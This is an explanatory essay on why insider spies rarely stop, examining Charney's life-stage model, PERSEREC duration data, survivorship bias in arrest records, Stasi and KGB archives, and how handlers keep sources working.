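# Why insiders who begin spying rarely stop

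## From the first act of espionage to a long-term arrangement

Espionage is the practice of obtaining secret information, most often a government's, for someone with no right to it. Intelligence services gather some secrets with satellites and intercepted messages, but they can get others only from people who have access to them. An insider spy is a person with authorised access to secrets who passes them to a foreign intelligence service, usually while keeping the job that gives the access. John Walker, a US Navy radioman arrested in 1985, had been spying for about 20 years. The outcry over his case led the US Defense Department to set up a research centre on the subject. A common belief is that insiders who start spying rarely stop.

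The International Spy Museum's glossary, *Language of Espionage*, defines an agent as somebody whom a service employs unofficially, often as a source, although in everyday speech the word often means a government officer. The glossary calls the professional who runs the agent a case officer or handler. The handler is a trained intelligence officer who directs, pays and reassures the agent, who is usually an amateur and may learn a little tradecraft (the methods of working in secret) on the job.

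### Volunteers and recruits

Volunteers offer secrets to a foreign service unasked, while recruits are people someone has sought out. Volunteers who turn up at an embassy or other official building are called walk-ins. Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the Defense Department's centre, published the fullest public count in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). She used open sources to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, a wider group than insider spies because it includes people who leaked to the press or broke export controls. Of the 207 she could classify, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Irvin (2016), in *NOIR*, writes that the spy seeks out the recruiter in most documented cases. That is right for Americans, though the majority is smaller than Irvin's wording suggests.

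Herbig's 87 recruits include 22 brought in by friends and 8 by relatives, as well as 57 brought in by foreign intelligence services. Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies they are likely to approach.

A foreign service has to consider whether a new volunteer is a dangle, someone the other side has sent to be recruited as a spy and feed the service false material. The volunteer, in turn, cannot be sure who is answering. Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Newsday's *US government employee charged with trying to give classified information*, he emailed another country to offer secret documents, saying he disagreed with the administration's values. Officials received a tip about the offer in March 2025. An undercover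 agent contacted Laatsch, who copied classified information onto a notepad and arranged to leave material in a park for the foreign government's representative. As Cullum (2026) reports in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, he was arrested after a drop on 29 May 2025 and pleaded guilty in August 2026. Posing as another country's service in this way is called a false-flag operation. Investigators also use the method on established spies, by pretending to come from their old handlers.

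The Washington Times (2026) reports that a Chinese intelligence officer recruited Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the assault ship USS *Essex*, through social media in February 2022. The officer posed as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilding company. This kind of approach lets the officer start with conversation and learn what the target knows and wants before anyone mentions secrets.

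### From a delivery to a routine

The first delivery gives the service material to read and evidence that the source has the access he claims. If the material is good, the service will usually want more, because a serving employee can answer later questions too. The handler therefore returns with requests, which intelligence officers call taskings, and a safer way to fulfil them.

Spies may be paid at this point, though many never are. SPYSCAPE's *Agent Handling 101* reports that many officers say an official payment, complete with receipt, helps to formalise the relationship. In Wei's case, prosecutors tied payments of more than $12,000 to specific requests for information, according to NextShark's *Former US Navy sailor sentenced in San Diego for Chinese espionage*.

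The two sides also need ways to communicate without being seen together. A dead drop is a hidden place where one person leaves material and another collects it later; in a timed drop, the second person collects it after a set period. A brush pass is a brief encounter in which one person hands something to the other. The handler and the spy agree on signals, such as a chalk mark to say that a drop is ready, or a harmless-looking postcard to say that all is well. Wei's arrangement had modern equivalents, including encrypted messaging, accounts that he deleted, and temporary online drop sites designed to erase what passed through them.

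Among Americans who began spying after 1990, meetings in person made up 57% of the methods of transmission that Herbig found in open sources, and dead drops made up 6%. These shares are rough because investigators often withhold such details. The meetings matter for what comes later because a handler who sees the spy regularly can notice doubts and respond to them.

After some months, a spy has what amounts to a second job, with a supervisor, assignments and perhaps pay. Wei's arrangement lasted about 18 months, from the first approach to his arrest as he reported for duty in August 2023. He was sentenced to 200 months in prison, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*.

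### Four meanings of stopping

People say that a spy "stopped" in four different situations. In a pause, the spy passes nothing for a while, perhaps out of fear or because the handler ordered it for safety, and later resumes. In a voluntary stop, the spy chooses to end the spying while still having access to secrets, and does not resume. Loss of access occurs when a transfer or retirement puts the secrets out of reach, whether or not the spy wanted to stop. The fourth situation is arrest, which ends the spying by force.

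The claim that spies rarely stop concerns the voluntary stop. Nobody doubts that spies retire or go to prison.

Arrests are therefore weaker evidence for the claim than they seem. Abraham Lemma, an IT contractor for several US agencies, passed dozens of highly classified documents to Ethiopian officials from 2021 until his arrest in August 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). Because he was arrested, nobody can know whether he would later have stopped on his own. Eight of Herbig's 209 offenders defected before prosecutors could bring them to court, and four killed themselves. It seems fair to group these cases with the arrests, since the authorities were closing in on them.

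Another 54 of the 209 are not evidence for or against the claim. The authorities intercepted them before they had passed anything, so they never had an arrangement they could have left.

The other categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. A pause looks the same from outside as a voluntary stop until the spy resumes, and a spy caught in the third year of silence might have resumed later or might have stopped for good. Transfers are also hard to classify, because someone who asks for a dull posting to become useless to a handler has, in a sense, chosen to stop, but a personnel file is unlikely to give that as the reason.

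The phrase "rarely stop" is also ambiguous. Spies might not want to stop, might want to but never try, or might try and fail. These cases need different explanations, and the best-known psychological account of insider spies is mostly about people who want to stop but don't try.

### Charney's stages

David Charney, a psychiatrist in Alexandria, Virginia, developed that account. He had treated employees of the US intelligence agencies for about a decade before he met any spies. In *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (Charney, 2010), he tries to replace the usual picture of spies as greedy or defective people. He divides an insider spy's life into ten stages. His account centres on what he calls "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". The failure might be a missed promotion or a collapsing marriage, and colleagues might think it minor.

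Three stages come before any spying. Early experiences make a person more susceptible, then stresses pile up, and in a crisis espionage comes to look like a solution. Recruitment brings relief. Charney calls this stage the honeymoon in *Life Stages of Insider Spy*, on his NOIR4USA website, and says it lasts one to several months. Money worries ease, the spy has new tradecraft to learn, and the handler seems to appreciate the spy's worth.

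Charney's fifth stage, remorse, bears most directly on stopping. The crisis that led to the decision to spy has passed, but the spy must still live with that decision. NOIR4USA's *Life Stages of the Insider Spy* describes the spy considering two ways out and rejecting both. One is to tell the handler that it was all a mistake, which Charney compares to trying to get out of an arrangement with the Mafia. The other is to confess to the employer, which would certainly end the spy's career, might lead to prison, and would bring disaster on the family. So the spy decides to keep spying and hope for the best. Charney thinks this sense of being stuck is common to insider spies, whatever their reasons for starting.

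The active career comes next. In Irvin's summary of the model, it can last from a few days to decades. Over a long career the original motive may disappear because the debts are paid, a hated boss moves on, or an ideology loses its appeal. The spying continues anyway because the spy is still trapped. The anxiety continues too, since a defector from the handler's service could name the spy at any time.

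Charney's seventh stage, dormancy, covers several different situations. A spy may deliberately produce less, hoping that the handler will lose interest. The handler may order the spy to go quiet for safety. A change of job may also remove the spy's access, in which case the handler is likely to push for a better posting or wait for one. Irvin writes that dormancy is usually temporary, but he gives no count of how many spies went dormant or how many resumed spying.

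The model's last three stages are the period before arrest, the arrest itself, and brooding in jail, so every spy in it gets caught. It has no stage for someone who passes documents for a year, decides to stop, and is never caught.

### What the model rests on

How Charney got his material explains that gap. He was a consultant to the defence of three captured Americans: Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen, both of the FBI, and Brian Regan, a master sergeant in the Air Force. He could visit each of them for up to two hours a week over a year, or about a hundred hours per man at most. Very few researchers outside government have had similar access. He also studied most of the other American cases he could find in open sources and talked to serving and former intelligence professionals.

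Three imprisoned spies are a small sample, as Irvin, who is sympathetic to the model, concedes. A bigger problem is that all three had been caught. A spy who stopped early and left no trace was less likely to be imprisoned and interviewed by a psychiatrist. Interviewing thirty prisoners would have the same defect, and reading about more cases does little to correct it, because newspapers generally report a case only after the spy is caught.

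Prisoners' accounts of their own motives may also be unreliable. When Charney first met Pitts, he suggested that Pitts could redeem himself a little by speaking openly about his motives. The suggestion was humane and may well have got Pitts talking, but a man in that position has an obvious reason to remember feeling remorse and having no way out. Herbig warns that captured spies tend to see their past intentions in a generous light, and she prefers evidence from the time of the crime where possible. Nothing suggests that the three men lied to Charney, but it is hard to know how trapped they felt while they were still spying.

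Jeffrey Carney, a former Air Force intelligence specialist who spied for East Germany and was not one of the three, says in a testimonial with NOIR4USA's *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy* that reading the stages made him tremble at the memory of his own case. This is some support for the model, although Carney, like the three, is a spy whose case became public, and websites choose which testimonials to publish. The model probably describes well how long-term spying feels to some of the people who do it, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all spies they are.

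### Proposed causes

Charney's stages include most of the explanations for why spies continue, and they can all be true at once. Handlers may hold on to a spy through friendship as well as threats. Spies may fear that quitting, and especially confessing, will expose them to prison and disgrace. They may come to depend on the money. They may also persuade themselves that what they did was justified, which makes it easier to do again.

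In all these explanations, the first act changes something in the spy or the spy's circumstances that makes the next act more likely. It may also be that the first act changes very little, and that whatever disposed a person to spy once continues to do so. Ursula Wilder's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists personality dysfunction, a state of crisis and ease of opportunity as essential conditions for entering espionage. Charney disagrees, and maintains that insider spies are made by what happens to them. Both positions are about why people begin spying. But personality usually outlasts a crisis, so if it is the larger cause, it may be enough to explain the later acts as well as the first.

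## How long spies go on, and what the records can show

The Defense Department's research centre, PERSEREC, has published four counts of American spies. They covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2017. Herbig's 2017 count seems to be the latest. The last three include figures for how long people spied, so they are the natural place to check whether spies rarely stop.

### The American figures

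Everyone in the counts is a US citizen. The researchers worked mainly from press reports, biographies and published case histories, and they included people who were never convicted. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, put 114 of their 150 people in the main category, which covers convictions for espionage, attempts and conspiracy as well as admissions of intent. Another 18 were charged with espionage but ended up with a lesser offence. Fourteen were never prosecuted even though the evidence was clear, for example because they defected or received immunity, and four killed themselves before their cases finished. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, added a category for people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power, because prosecutors were using that charge more often.

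Totals depend heavily on rules like these. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) counted 1,485 identified spies on US soil between 1990 and 2019, while Herbig counted 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015. Neither figure is the total number of spies, and the two don't conflict, because Nowrasteh was studying immigration and counted foreigners too.

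Herbig's 2017 figures for duration, by the period in which people began, are these:

| Began | Caught before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| All | 54 | 38 | 61 | 56 |

Of the 155 who passed something, 117 (about three quarters) went on for at least a year, and 56 went on for five years or more.

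Herbig and Wiskoff describe espionage as typically short-lived, which is accurate if people who tried to spy but passed nothing are counted. On their figures, 69 of the 150 people either failed at the first attempt or lasted less than a year, but 39 of those 69 had passed nothing. Of the 111 who had passed something, 81 lasted a year or more, so the description is misleading for people who succeed in becoming spies.

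The same thing happens with the 1980s, which Herbig treats as an anomaly because just over half of that decade's spies never got started or lasted under a year. Many young servicemen tried to sell secrets in those years but encountered an investigator right away. Among the decade's spies who did deliver something, 42% lasted five years or more, close to the 40% in the earlier period.

The drop after 1990 is harder to interpret. Only a quarter of the recent spies who passed anything lasted five years. Herbig calls the trend heartening, and counterintelligence may well have improved. But some of the drop must come from timing. A spy who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by 2015, and one who began in 1995 and was still undiscovered in 2015 is not in the table.

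Herbig warned in 2008 that the proportions for the recent period might change as more cases came to light, and the figures for earlier periods changed too. Between the 2008 and 2017 reports, the two groups who began before 1990 grew by six people, and the net increase was entirely among those who spied for five years or more. Some of the earlier spies Herbig added, such as Marta Velazquez, had come to light only since 2008. People who stopped after a few months could also have been discovered in those nine years, but the number who spied for less than five years did not grow. Six is a small number, but the pattern is what one would expect if late discoveries are mostly of people who spied for a long time.

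### The spies nobody catches

Taylor and Snow (2010) note that their set of American Cold War spies leaves out undetected traitors. Charney's prison interviews and every other count of known spies have the same gap. It is probably widest for people who stopped early, because someone who spies for a month gives investigators much less time to notice something than someone who spies for twenty years.

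An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 insiders start passing secrets. Fifty stop for good after one year, and the other fifty carry on for ten. Each year investigators catch one in ten of those still active, and they never catch anyone who has stopped.

In the first year, investigators catch ten people, five from each half. The remaining 45 quitters then stop and are never caught. Over the next nine years, investigators catch about 28 of the persistent spies and miss the other 17. A researcher who later collects the cases will have about 38 spies, all of whom were still spying when they were arrested. Those cases leave out the 45 of the original 100 who stopped by choice, so the researcher could easily conclude that spies never do.

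How long the 38 had been spying would not reveal that anyone had quit either. The next table compares the 38 with a second imaginary group, which has the same chance of capture but no quitters, and with Herbig's 155 real people who passed something.

| | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, half quit after a year | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Invented, nobody quits | 15% | 48% | 37% |
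| Herbig's 155 | 25% | 39% | 36% |

The group with the quitters fits a little better, but that means almost nothing because the rates are made up. If investigators catch beginners more easily than experienced spies, for example, the group without quitters could fit just as well. Durations like Herbig's are compatible with no spies stopping and also with half of them stopping after a year.

Insiders who really stop can still be caught. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on a US Navy destroyer, began emailing a jihadist website in London in late 2000. Prosecutors said that he sent its publishers a plan of his battle group's coming voyage to the Persian Gulf. He isn't an insider spy in the strict sense, since the recipients were not a foreign service, but Herbig includes him. He left the Navy in 2002 with an honourable discharge. British police later raided the home of the website's founder and found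 the plan on a floppy disk. Then Abujihaad's former roommate, under arrest for planning an attack on a shopping mall, told investigators that Abujihaad had wept and started deleting emails when he heard of the founder's arrest. The FBI arrested Abujihaad in 2007, about five years after he left the Navy, but it took two unrelated terrorism investigations to find him.

The one-in-ten rate is also a guess. Ordinary vetting catches very few active spies, and Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six Americans who went through security screening and kept their clearances while spying.

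The table also understates how long the spies in it would have gone on if left alone, because arrest cut their careers short. The most careful long-term spies are missing from it, along with the quitters. Both problems make it hard to say how long a typical career lasts. The figures still can't serve as evidence about voluntary stops, because they never include a spy who stops and stays hidden.

Even a spy whom the authorities have identified may not appear in the records. For much of the early Cold War, American officials preferred to remove spies from their jobs quietly, partly to avoid discussing secrets in open court. From 1954 until President Ford ended the arrangement in 1976, a secret agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer an accused employee to the Justice Department. Attorney General Griffin Bell then pushed for trials, and new laws in 1978 and 1980 made it easier to protect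 secrets during investigations and in court. Herbig and Wiskoff record 11 prosecuted cases from 1966 to 1975 and 62 arrests in the 1980s. It is unclear whether the old policy makes the recorded durations of spying too long or too short on average. Officials might have prosecuted the worst offenders anyway, who tended to be the long-serving ones, or might have been most eager to keep those cases secret.

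European counts also start from publicly known cases. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) has studied 70 people convicted of spying in 20 countries, 47 of them with links to Russia. An earlier FOI study covered 62 people, 42 of whom had been convicted. One of the agency's researchers thought they were only the tip of the iceberg, according to FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI* reports that the newer study describes both long-term infiltration and recruits whom services use quickly and then discard. If the use of short-term recruits is spreading, spies' careers will get shorter whether or not they want to stop.

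### Records from the other side

The best way around the problem is to use the records intelligence services kept on their own sources. A service keeps a file on a spy whether or not he is ever caught, and it has good reason to note when he stops being useful. Three large collections of these records are now at least partly public.

Venona, an American project to decode Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s, confirmed that many Americans had spied for the Soviet Union during the war. Herbig and Wiskoff put the number at several dozen in the 1930s and several hundred during the war, and say it fell sharply in the first years of the Cold War. American courts convicted only a handful in the 1950s.

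A conviction record can show very little of what a spy did. William Weisband spied for the Soviets throughout the 1940s and told them in 1946 that the Americans were reading some of their cables. The FBI later identified him from those cables. He refused to admit anything, prosecutors would not reveal Venona in court, and he served a year for contempt. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, gave the Soviets atomic bomb secrets during the war. The FBI investigated him in the early 1950s, but prosecutors did not charge him, and the public learned what he had done only in 1996. Neither man is among PERSEREC's 209, because the centre keeps its wartime cases in a separate database.

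So hundreds of American spies stopped spying, most of them for reasons other than an espionage conviction. This is real evidence against the crude version of the claim, that only prison ends a spy's career, but much weaker evidence that spies stop voluntarily. Some of these people fled, others made deals with the government, and officials removed others from sensitive work. The end of the war must also have eliminated many jobs that gave access to secrets. And someone whose name disappears from partly decoded cables may have quit, or may appear in the messages that nobody managed to read.

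The notebooks of Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, give more detail on individual cases. He worked in the KGB's archives in the mid-1990s for a book project that the Russian foreign intelligence service supported. According to the Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks*, he filled eight notebooks and some loose pages with document summaries, transcriptions and his own notes. In *Introduction, Alexander Vassiliev’s Notebooks*, Haynes and Klehr (2009) describe where the material came from and how they used it for a history of the KGB in America that they wrote with Vassiliev.

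The notebooks can supply dates that no court would have. The American journalist I. F. Stone was a knowing Soviet agent from 1936 to 1938, according to an article at the History News Network, which adds that his relations with the KGB after the Second World War remain very uncertain. Stone had no official secrets to pass, so he was not an insider spy, but his case shows that historians can know when a source started and apparently stopped without being sure that he stopped for good. Nobody seems to have used the notebooks to count how each source's work ended. Such a count would be useful, though it would be limited to the files that Vassiliev saw and chose to copy.

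### What Stasi informers can and can't tell us

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, left by far the largest collection of records. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs estimates that about 600,000 people worked for it as unofficial informers between 1950 and 1989. That is many more than it ever had at one time, so most of them must have stopped, for one reason or another, before the ministry closed.

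The ministry's internal dictionary, MfS (1985), lists the standard reasons for ending a collaboration. Officers could stop working with an informer who was persistently dishonest, turned out to be a double agent, lost his cover or had no further use. They could also do so if long illness, marriage or looking after children made the work impossible, or if the informer flatly refused to continue. Before letting anyone go, though, the officer had to check whether the informer could still be useful, if necessary in a new position that the ministry would arrange.

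The entry is good evidence that informers quit by choice often enough for the ministry to have a rule about it. It is also evidence that the ministry first looked for other explanations for an informer's uselessness and for other work he could do. It contains no numbers, so it can't show whether refusals were a tenth of all endings or half.

Manfred Hempel, a senior Stasi officer, wrote an internal dissertation on how the ministry recruited informers. He drew on interviews with people who had refused to collaborate or had broken it off between 1961 and 1966. In a note on that work, he says that the decision to collaborate is a recurring process rather than a single act. This is a striking view from a practitioner, because people usually picture one decision at the start and only momentum afterwards. One obvious weakness of his evidence is that the people he cites were explaining themselves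 to the secret police, and most of them would have chosen a reason that was unlikely to cause trouble.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to insider spies. Most informers reported on neighbours and colleagues to their own government. An informer who quit might have worried about his career, but informing was not a crime under East German law, so the state could not prosecute him for it. An insider spy has betrayed his employer and remains guilty after he stops. The informer totals also include people who did no more than lend the ministry a flat, a postal address or a telephone, according to BStU (2014), a research report by the agency that kept the Stasi's files. Ending such an arrangement is very different from leaving a handler who has copies of everything the spy has stolen.

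The closest match is the West Germans who spied for East Germany. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch had about 1,550 of them at the end, some with jobs in government. Herbstritt (2017) points out that, unlike soldiers, they had no duty to serve. The best available test of the claim would be to follow all of them from recruitment to the last meeting, including those whose cases never reached a court, if somebody could do that.

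Maddrell, in *Im Fadenkreuz der Stasi*, writes that the Stasi's network at home and abroad has been completely uncovered. That claim seems too strong for the western agents. The main source on them is the Rosenholz files, a set of filmed index cards. Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011), an account of a talk by Müller-Enbergs, explains that the filming ended in January 1988 and that names beginning with La, Le and Li are missing. Many of the cards are for people who never spied. Some were acquaintances of an agent, and others were West Germans whose identities the Stasi had used for forged passports.

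The same account mentions that a West German could no longer be prosecuted for espionage after five years. As in the invented example, a study based on trials would therefore leave out a spy who had quit six years before anyone found his card, but would include a colleague who kept going.

None of these collections can support an estimate of how often spies stop, but together they indicate that voluntary stops are probably more common than lists of arrested spies suggest. Insiders with real access to secrets may rarely stop, or they may stop fairly often, usually without anyone noticing.

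### Two explanations of persistence

Many spies do go on for years, and that needs explaining no matter how many others quit. Criminologists have a similar puzzle in explaining why people who have broken the law are more likely than others to break it again. Nagin and Paternoster (2000) review at least two processes that could explain this in *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*.

One explanation is state dependence, which means that a first act of spying makes later ones more likely. Handlers, fear, money and self-justification might all have this effect. The other is stable disposition, which Nagin and Paternoster call population heterogeneity, where people differ from the start in how likely they are to spy.

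Both explanations can be true at once. If people keep spying mainly because of the first act, an employer might get them back by offering a way out soon afterwards. If the main cause is their disposition, few would accept such an offer, and the employer should concentrate on whom it hires.

State dependence and disposition are hard to tell apart by studying offenders. Imagine two offices, each with 1,000 clerks who handle secret papers. In the first office, which has pure state dependence, every clerk has a 10% chance of stealing a document in any year until their first theft, and a 50% chance in every later year. In the second office, which has pure disposition, 200 clerks have a 50% chance every year, the other 800 would never steal, and stealing changes nobody.

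In both offices, about 100 clerks steal something in the first year, and 50 of them steal again in the second. Someone who interviewed only these thieves would find no difference between the offices. The offices differ in how many of the other 900 clerks start stealing later. In the first office, about 90 start in the second year and 81 more in the third. In the second office, about 50 start in the second year and 25 more in the third, because fewer willing clerks remain who have not already stolen.

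To separate the explanations, a researcher has to follow a whole group of people over time, including those who never offend. Criminologists can sometimes do this. Some data cover the same few hundred males from age 10 to 31 and record every conviction. Allowing for disposition can reverse the answer. In one body of data on young offenders, those who started early appeared more likely to offend later, but when the researchers took account of underlying differences between the youths, the late starters were more at risk.

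Nothing like this exists for espionage, probably because known spies are so rare. The number of known active American spies peaked in 1985, at 35 by Herbig and Wiskoff's count. The Defense Department alone had 4.3 million security clearances in force that year. That is very roughly one known spy for every 120,000 clearances, so even a very large study of cleared staff might include no spies. The existing files usually begin when somebody becomes suspicious, and they contain little about colleagues with the same debts and access who did not spy.

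Another approach would be to compare people separated only by chance. For example, two equally determined volunteers might write to an embassy, and one of the letters might get lost. If the volunteer whose letter arrived was still trying to spy five years later and the other had forgotten the idea, the first act would explain the difference.

PERSEREC's data are poorly suited to such a comparison, although they include both people who passed information and people who failed at the first attempt. Failure usually meant arrest, so the data can't show what those people would have done next. The two groups were also very different from the start. In Herbig and Wiskoff's figures, the median age was 24 for people who failed and 34 for people who passed information. Volunteers made up 92% of those who failed, compared with 53% of those who passed information.

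The collapse of East Germany came closer to a proper experiment, because its agents in the West lost their handlers within a few months for reasons unrelated to their characters. A fair number should have looked for another service if disposition had kept them spying, whereas most should have stopped if their handlers had kept them at it. The Rosenholz cards can't show which happened, because the filming ended almost two years before the Berlin Wall came down.

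## How handlers keep a source working

Intelligence services have written a good deal about handling sources, mostly to train their own officers, and some of it is now public. In *Work With Walk-ins*, Serov (1962) used recent successes and blunders to teach officers of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service he headed. Half a century later, Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, tried to give CIA training a better basis in psychology. Such texts are good evidence of what services want their officers to do, but weaker evidence that the methods work, because teachers pick cases that make their point.

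CIA officers have long used the acronym MICE to remember why people spy: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. Burkett thinks officers learn from it to look for weaknesses to exploit, and he doubts that a bruised ego, for example, will keep someone spying for decades. His replacement for MICE, RASCLS, uses six principles from Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get people to agree. People tend to return favours (reciprocation), defer to authority, want what is scarce, stay consistent with earlier commitments, go along with people they like, and copy what others do (social proof). A handler can use these tendencies at every meeting, long after the spy's original motive has faded.

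Burkett offers no data on agents, though. Cialdini's experiments dealt with ordinary requests, and Burkett applies the principles to famous spies whose stories he already knows. At least one of the six principles will fit almost any spy who kept spying.

### Small requests and signed receipts

A handler usually begins by asking for something that hardly feels like a betrayal. Burkett's example is an office's internal telephone directory. Once the source has handed it over, the handler can ask for something more secret and point out that the source has already agreed to share information. Burkett stresses that this need not be blackmail, because the handler is appealing to the source's wish to be consistent.

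An officer can also make a request feel small by asking for something bigger first. Cialdini tells of a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and then, when he hesitated, a one-dollar chocolate bar. Cialdini bought two bars, although he says he doesn't like chocolate. The boy had seemed to give way, so Cialdini felt he should too. Burkett suggests that case officers use the same technique to make early assignments seem less burdensome.

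Paperwork gives the service a record of what the source has done, but that record may not be enough to control him. One of Serov's cases was D, a gambler with a job in an important military establishment in a NATO country. GRU officers photographed his personal papers, had him sign receipts for his money, and got him to agree in his own handwriting to work for them regularly. He still missed appointments, came to meetings drunk, and repeatedly threatened to stop unless the GRU paid him large sums. The officers had proof of his guilt, but they put up with this because his material was very valuable, and he knew how much they wanted more of it.

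### Routine and friendship

Serov thought his officers did better with M, who badly needed money when he walked into a Soviet embassy in Europe. M had no sympathy for the Soviet Union and agreed only to sell documents one at a time, when he chose. The case officer began asking about his family and home life, and they became friendly. The officer learned M's exact job, addresses and telephone numbers, and set up signals that let either man call an urgent meeting. Soon M was regularly delivering top secret material.

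Under the first arrangement, M had to decide to commit a crime every time he needed money, whereas under the second he had to ignore a signal from a friend to avoid committing one. That seems a likely way for handling to prolong a spy's career, although Serov may give his officer too much credit, because M still needed money and might have become a regular seller without the friendship.

Burkett wants the handler to become one of the few people, perhaps the only one, who understands the agent. He thinks Pyotr Popov, a GRU officer who spied for the CIA in the 1950s, did so partly for the sake of his case officer, George Kisevalter, who reminded Popov of his older brother. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* has a similar story from Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer who prayed with an agent from a country that did not allow religion. An agent in such a relationship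 would lose a lot by quitting, because he can't discuss the most dangerous part of his life with anyone else.

Officers who rely on money can damage their relationship with an agent. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, an early Cold War case officer who often saw American colleagues cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline. Felix thought this turned agents into mere pensioners, who often supplied very unreliable information.

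A handler can also keep a source motivated after the original reason for spying has gone. New Lines Magazine's *You Don’t Have to Be Recruited to Work for Russian Intelligence* describes a 1977 KGB manual that includes the case of "Lan", an anti-communist politician. Lan began passing on what his government was telling the Americans because the Soviet Union had taken his country's side in a dispute with a neighbour. The dispute ended, but Lan continued. His KGB contact avoided arguing with him about socialism and kept encouraging his distrust of the United States. The KGB called Lan a confidential contact, which was a looser arrangement than being a recruited agent, so he could presumably have stopped more easily than most insider spies.

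Friendship can't explain every long career, because some spies rarely see their handlers. Espionage History Archive's *KGB Foreign Counterintelligence* (2016) translates an interview in which Viktor Cherkashin, a retired KGB colonel, claims that officers and agents normally have no personal contact and use dead drops. He seems to be describing good practice rather than what most services do, since Herbig found that recent American spies often met their contacts in person. But his claim was partly true of his most famous source, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames. In Washington, Ames mostly handed over his material at lunches with a go-between, Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat who specialised in arms control.

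### Promises of protection

Cherkashin was the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the Soviet embassy in Washington when Ames offered his services in April 1985. In his memoir *Spy Handler*, which Burkett quotes, he recalls assuring Ames that the KGB's one concern was his security and that it would follow his rules. He then asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing which of its own people might inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union. Burkett credits Cherkashin's expert handling with turning a man who wanted to make one sale into a long-term source.

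The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), by contrast, reports that Ames told investigators nobody in the KGB had prompted him to continue or promised him more money. He had planned a single sale for $50,000 and thought he was finished when he got the money in May. On 13 June he gave Chuvakhin five to seven pounds of documents, which identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources.

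The two accounts may describe different meetings, but they differ on whose idea it was to go further. Neither man is an ideal witness, since Cherkashin was writing a book about his own successes and Ames told a senator that he could not really reconstruct his thinking in those weeks. Both men say Ames named the sources partly to protect himself from them. As an experienced intelligence officer, Ames could easily have thought of that danger without Cherkashin's help. In *Spy Handler*, a review of the memoir, Ehrman (2005) notes that even Cherkashin admits he did not have to seek Ames out.

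The KGB did not protect Ames very well. Cherkashin was careful at first, flying to Moscow to report to the head of foreign intelligence in person and bypassing everyone in between (Los Angeles Times, 1997). But the KGB then arrested so many of the people Ames had named that the CIA realised something was badly wrong. Ames's handlers told him they regretted putting him in this position, but their political leaders had felt they had little choice. Cherkashin later accused the KGB of exposing Ames through those arrests (Deseret News, *Ex-Soviet Spy Says KGB Exposed Ames*).

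Ames went on spying until the FBI arrested him in 1994. If he had kept spying mainly because he was promised safety, the earlier arrests of agents he had betrayed should have given him a strong reason to stop.

Promises of rescue are harder for a spy to check, because he learns whether they will be kept only when he needs them. Some services have kept them. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who gave secrets to the KGB, escaped the FBI in 1985 and settled in the Soviet Union. The CIA and MI6 promised to look after Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, if he moved to the West. He never got there, but the CIA secretly sent his family most of the profits from a book about him.

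Other spies have received less help. In Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview*, the KGB general who had overseen John Walker's spying insisted that his service always helped its friends, but thought it rather late for Walker to ask. Vasilev, who was convicted in Estonia of working with Russian intelligence, told VSquare that he had expected the Russian embassy to take some interest in how he was doing. Its representative visited him twice after his arrest. He asked for another visit after the verdict and was still waiting when VSquare interviewed him.

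### When a threat works

Soviet manuals discuss blackmail mainly as a way of recruiting people. *The Practice of Recruiting Americans in the USA and Third Countries*, by Bruslov, Skvortsov and other KGB instructors, includes information that could cost an official his job among the possible grounds for an approach. A more cautious manual from 1969 advises officers to offer help out of a bad situation instead of applying pressure directly, according to The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents' Networks* (2018). A threat works only if the target is hiding something and fears publicity. Even then the recruit is unreliable, and some agree to cooperate and then report the approach to their own side.

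The CIA also doubts the value of coercion. Burkett writes that its training discourages the practice because coerced agents are often resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. The FBI was apparently more willing to try it. It threatened to expose senior KGB officer Dimitri Yakushkin's affair in Washington, but he loudly rejected the approach.

Once a person has spied, however, the service knows a secret far more dangerous to him than an affair. If he tries to quit, the service could tell his employer about the spying. But it would then lose any chance of getting him back, and it might reveal its methods or cause a diplomatic row. Whether the threat is believable depends on how much the service would gain by carrying it out, compared with what it would lose.

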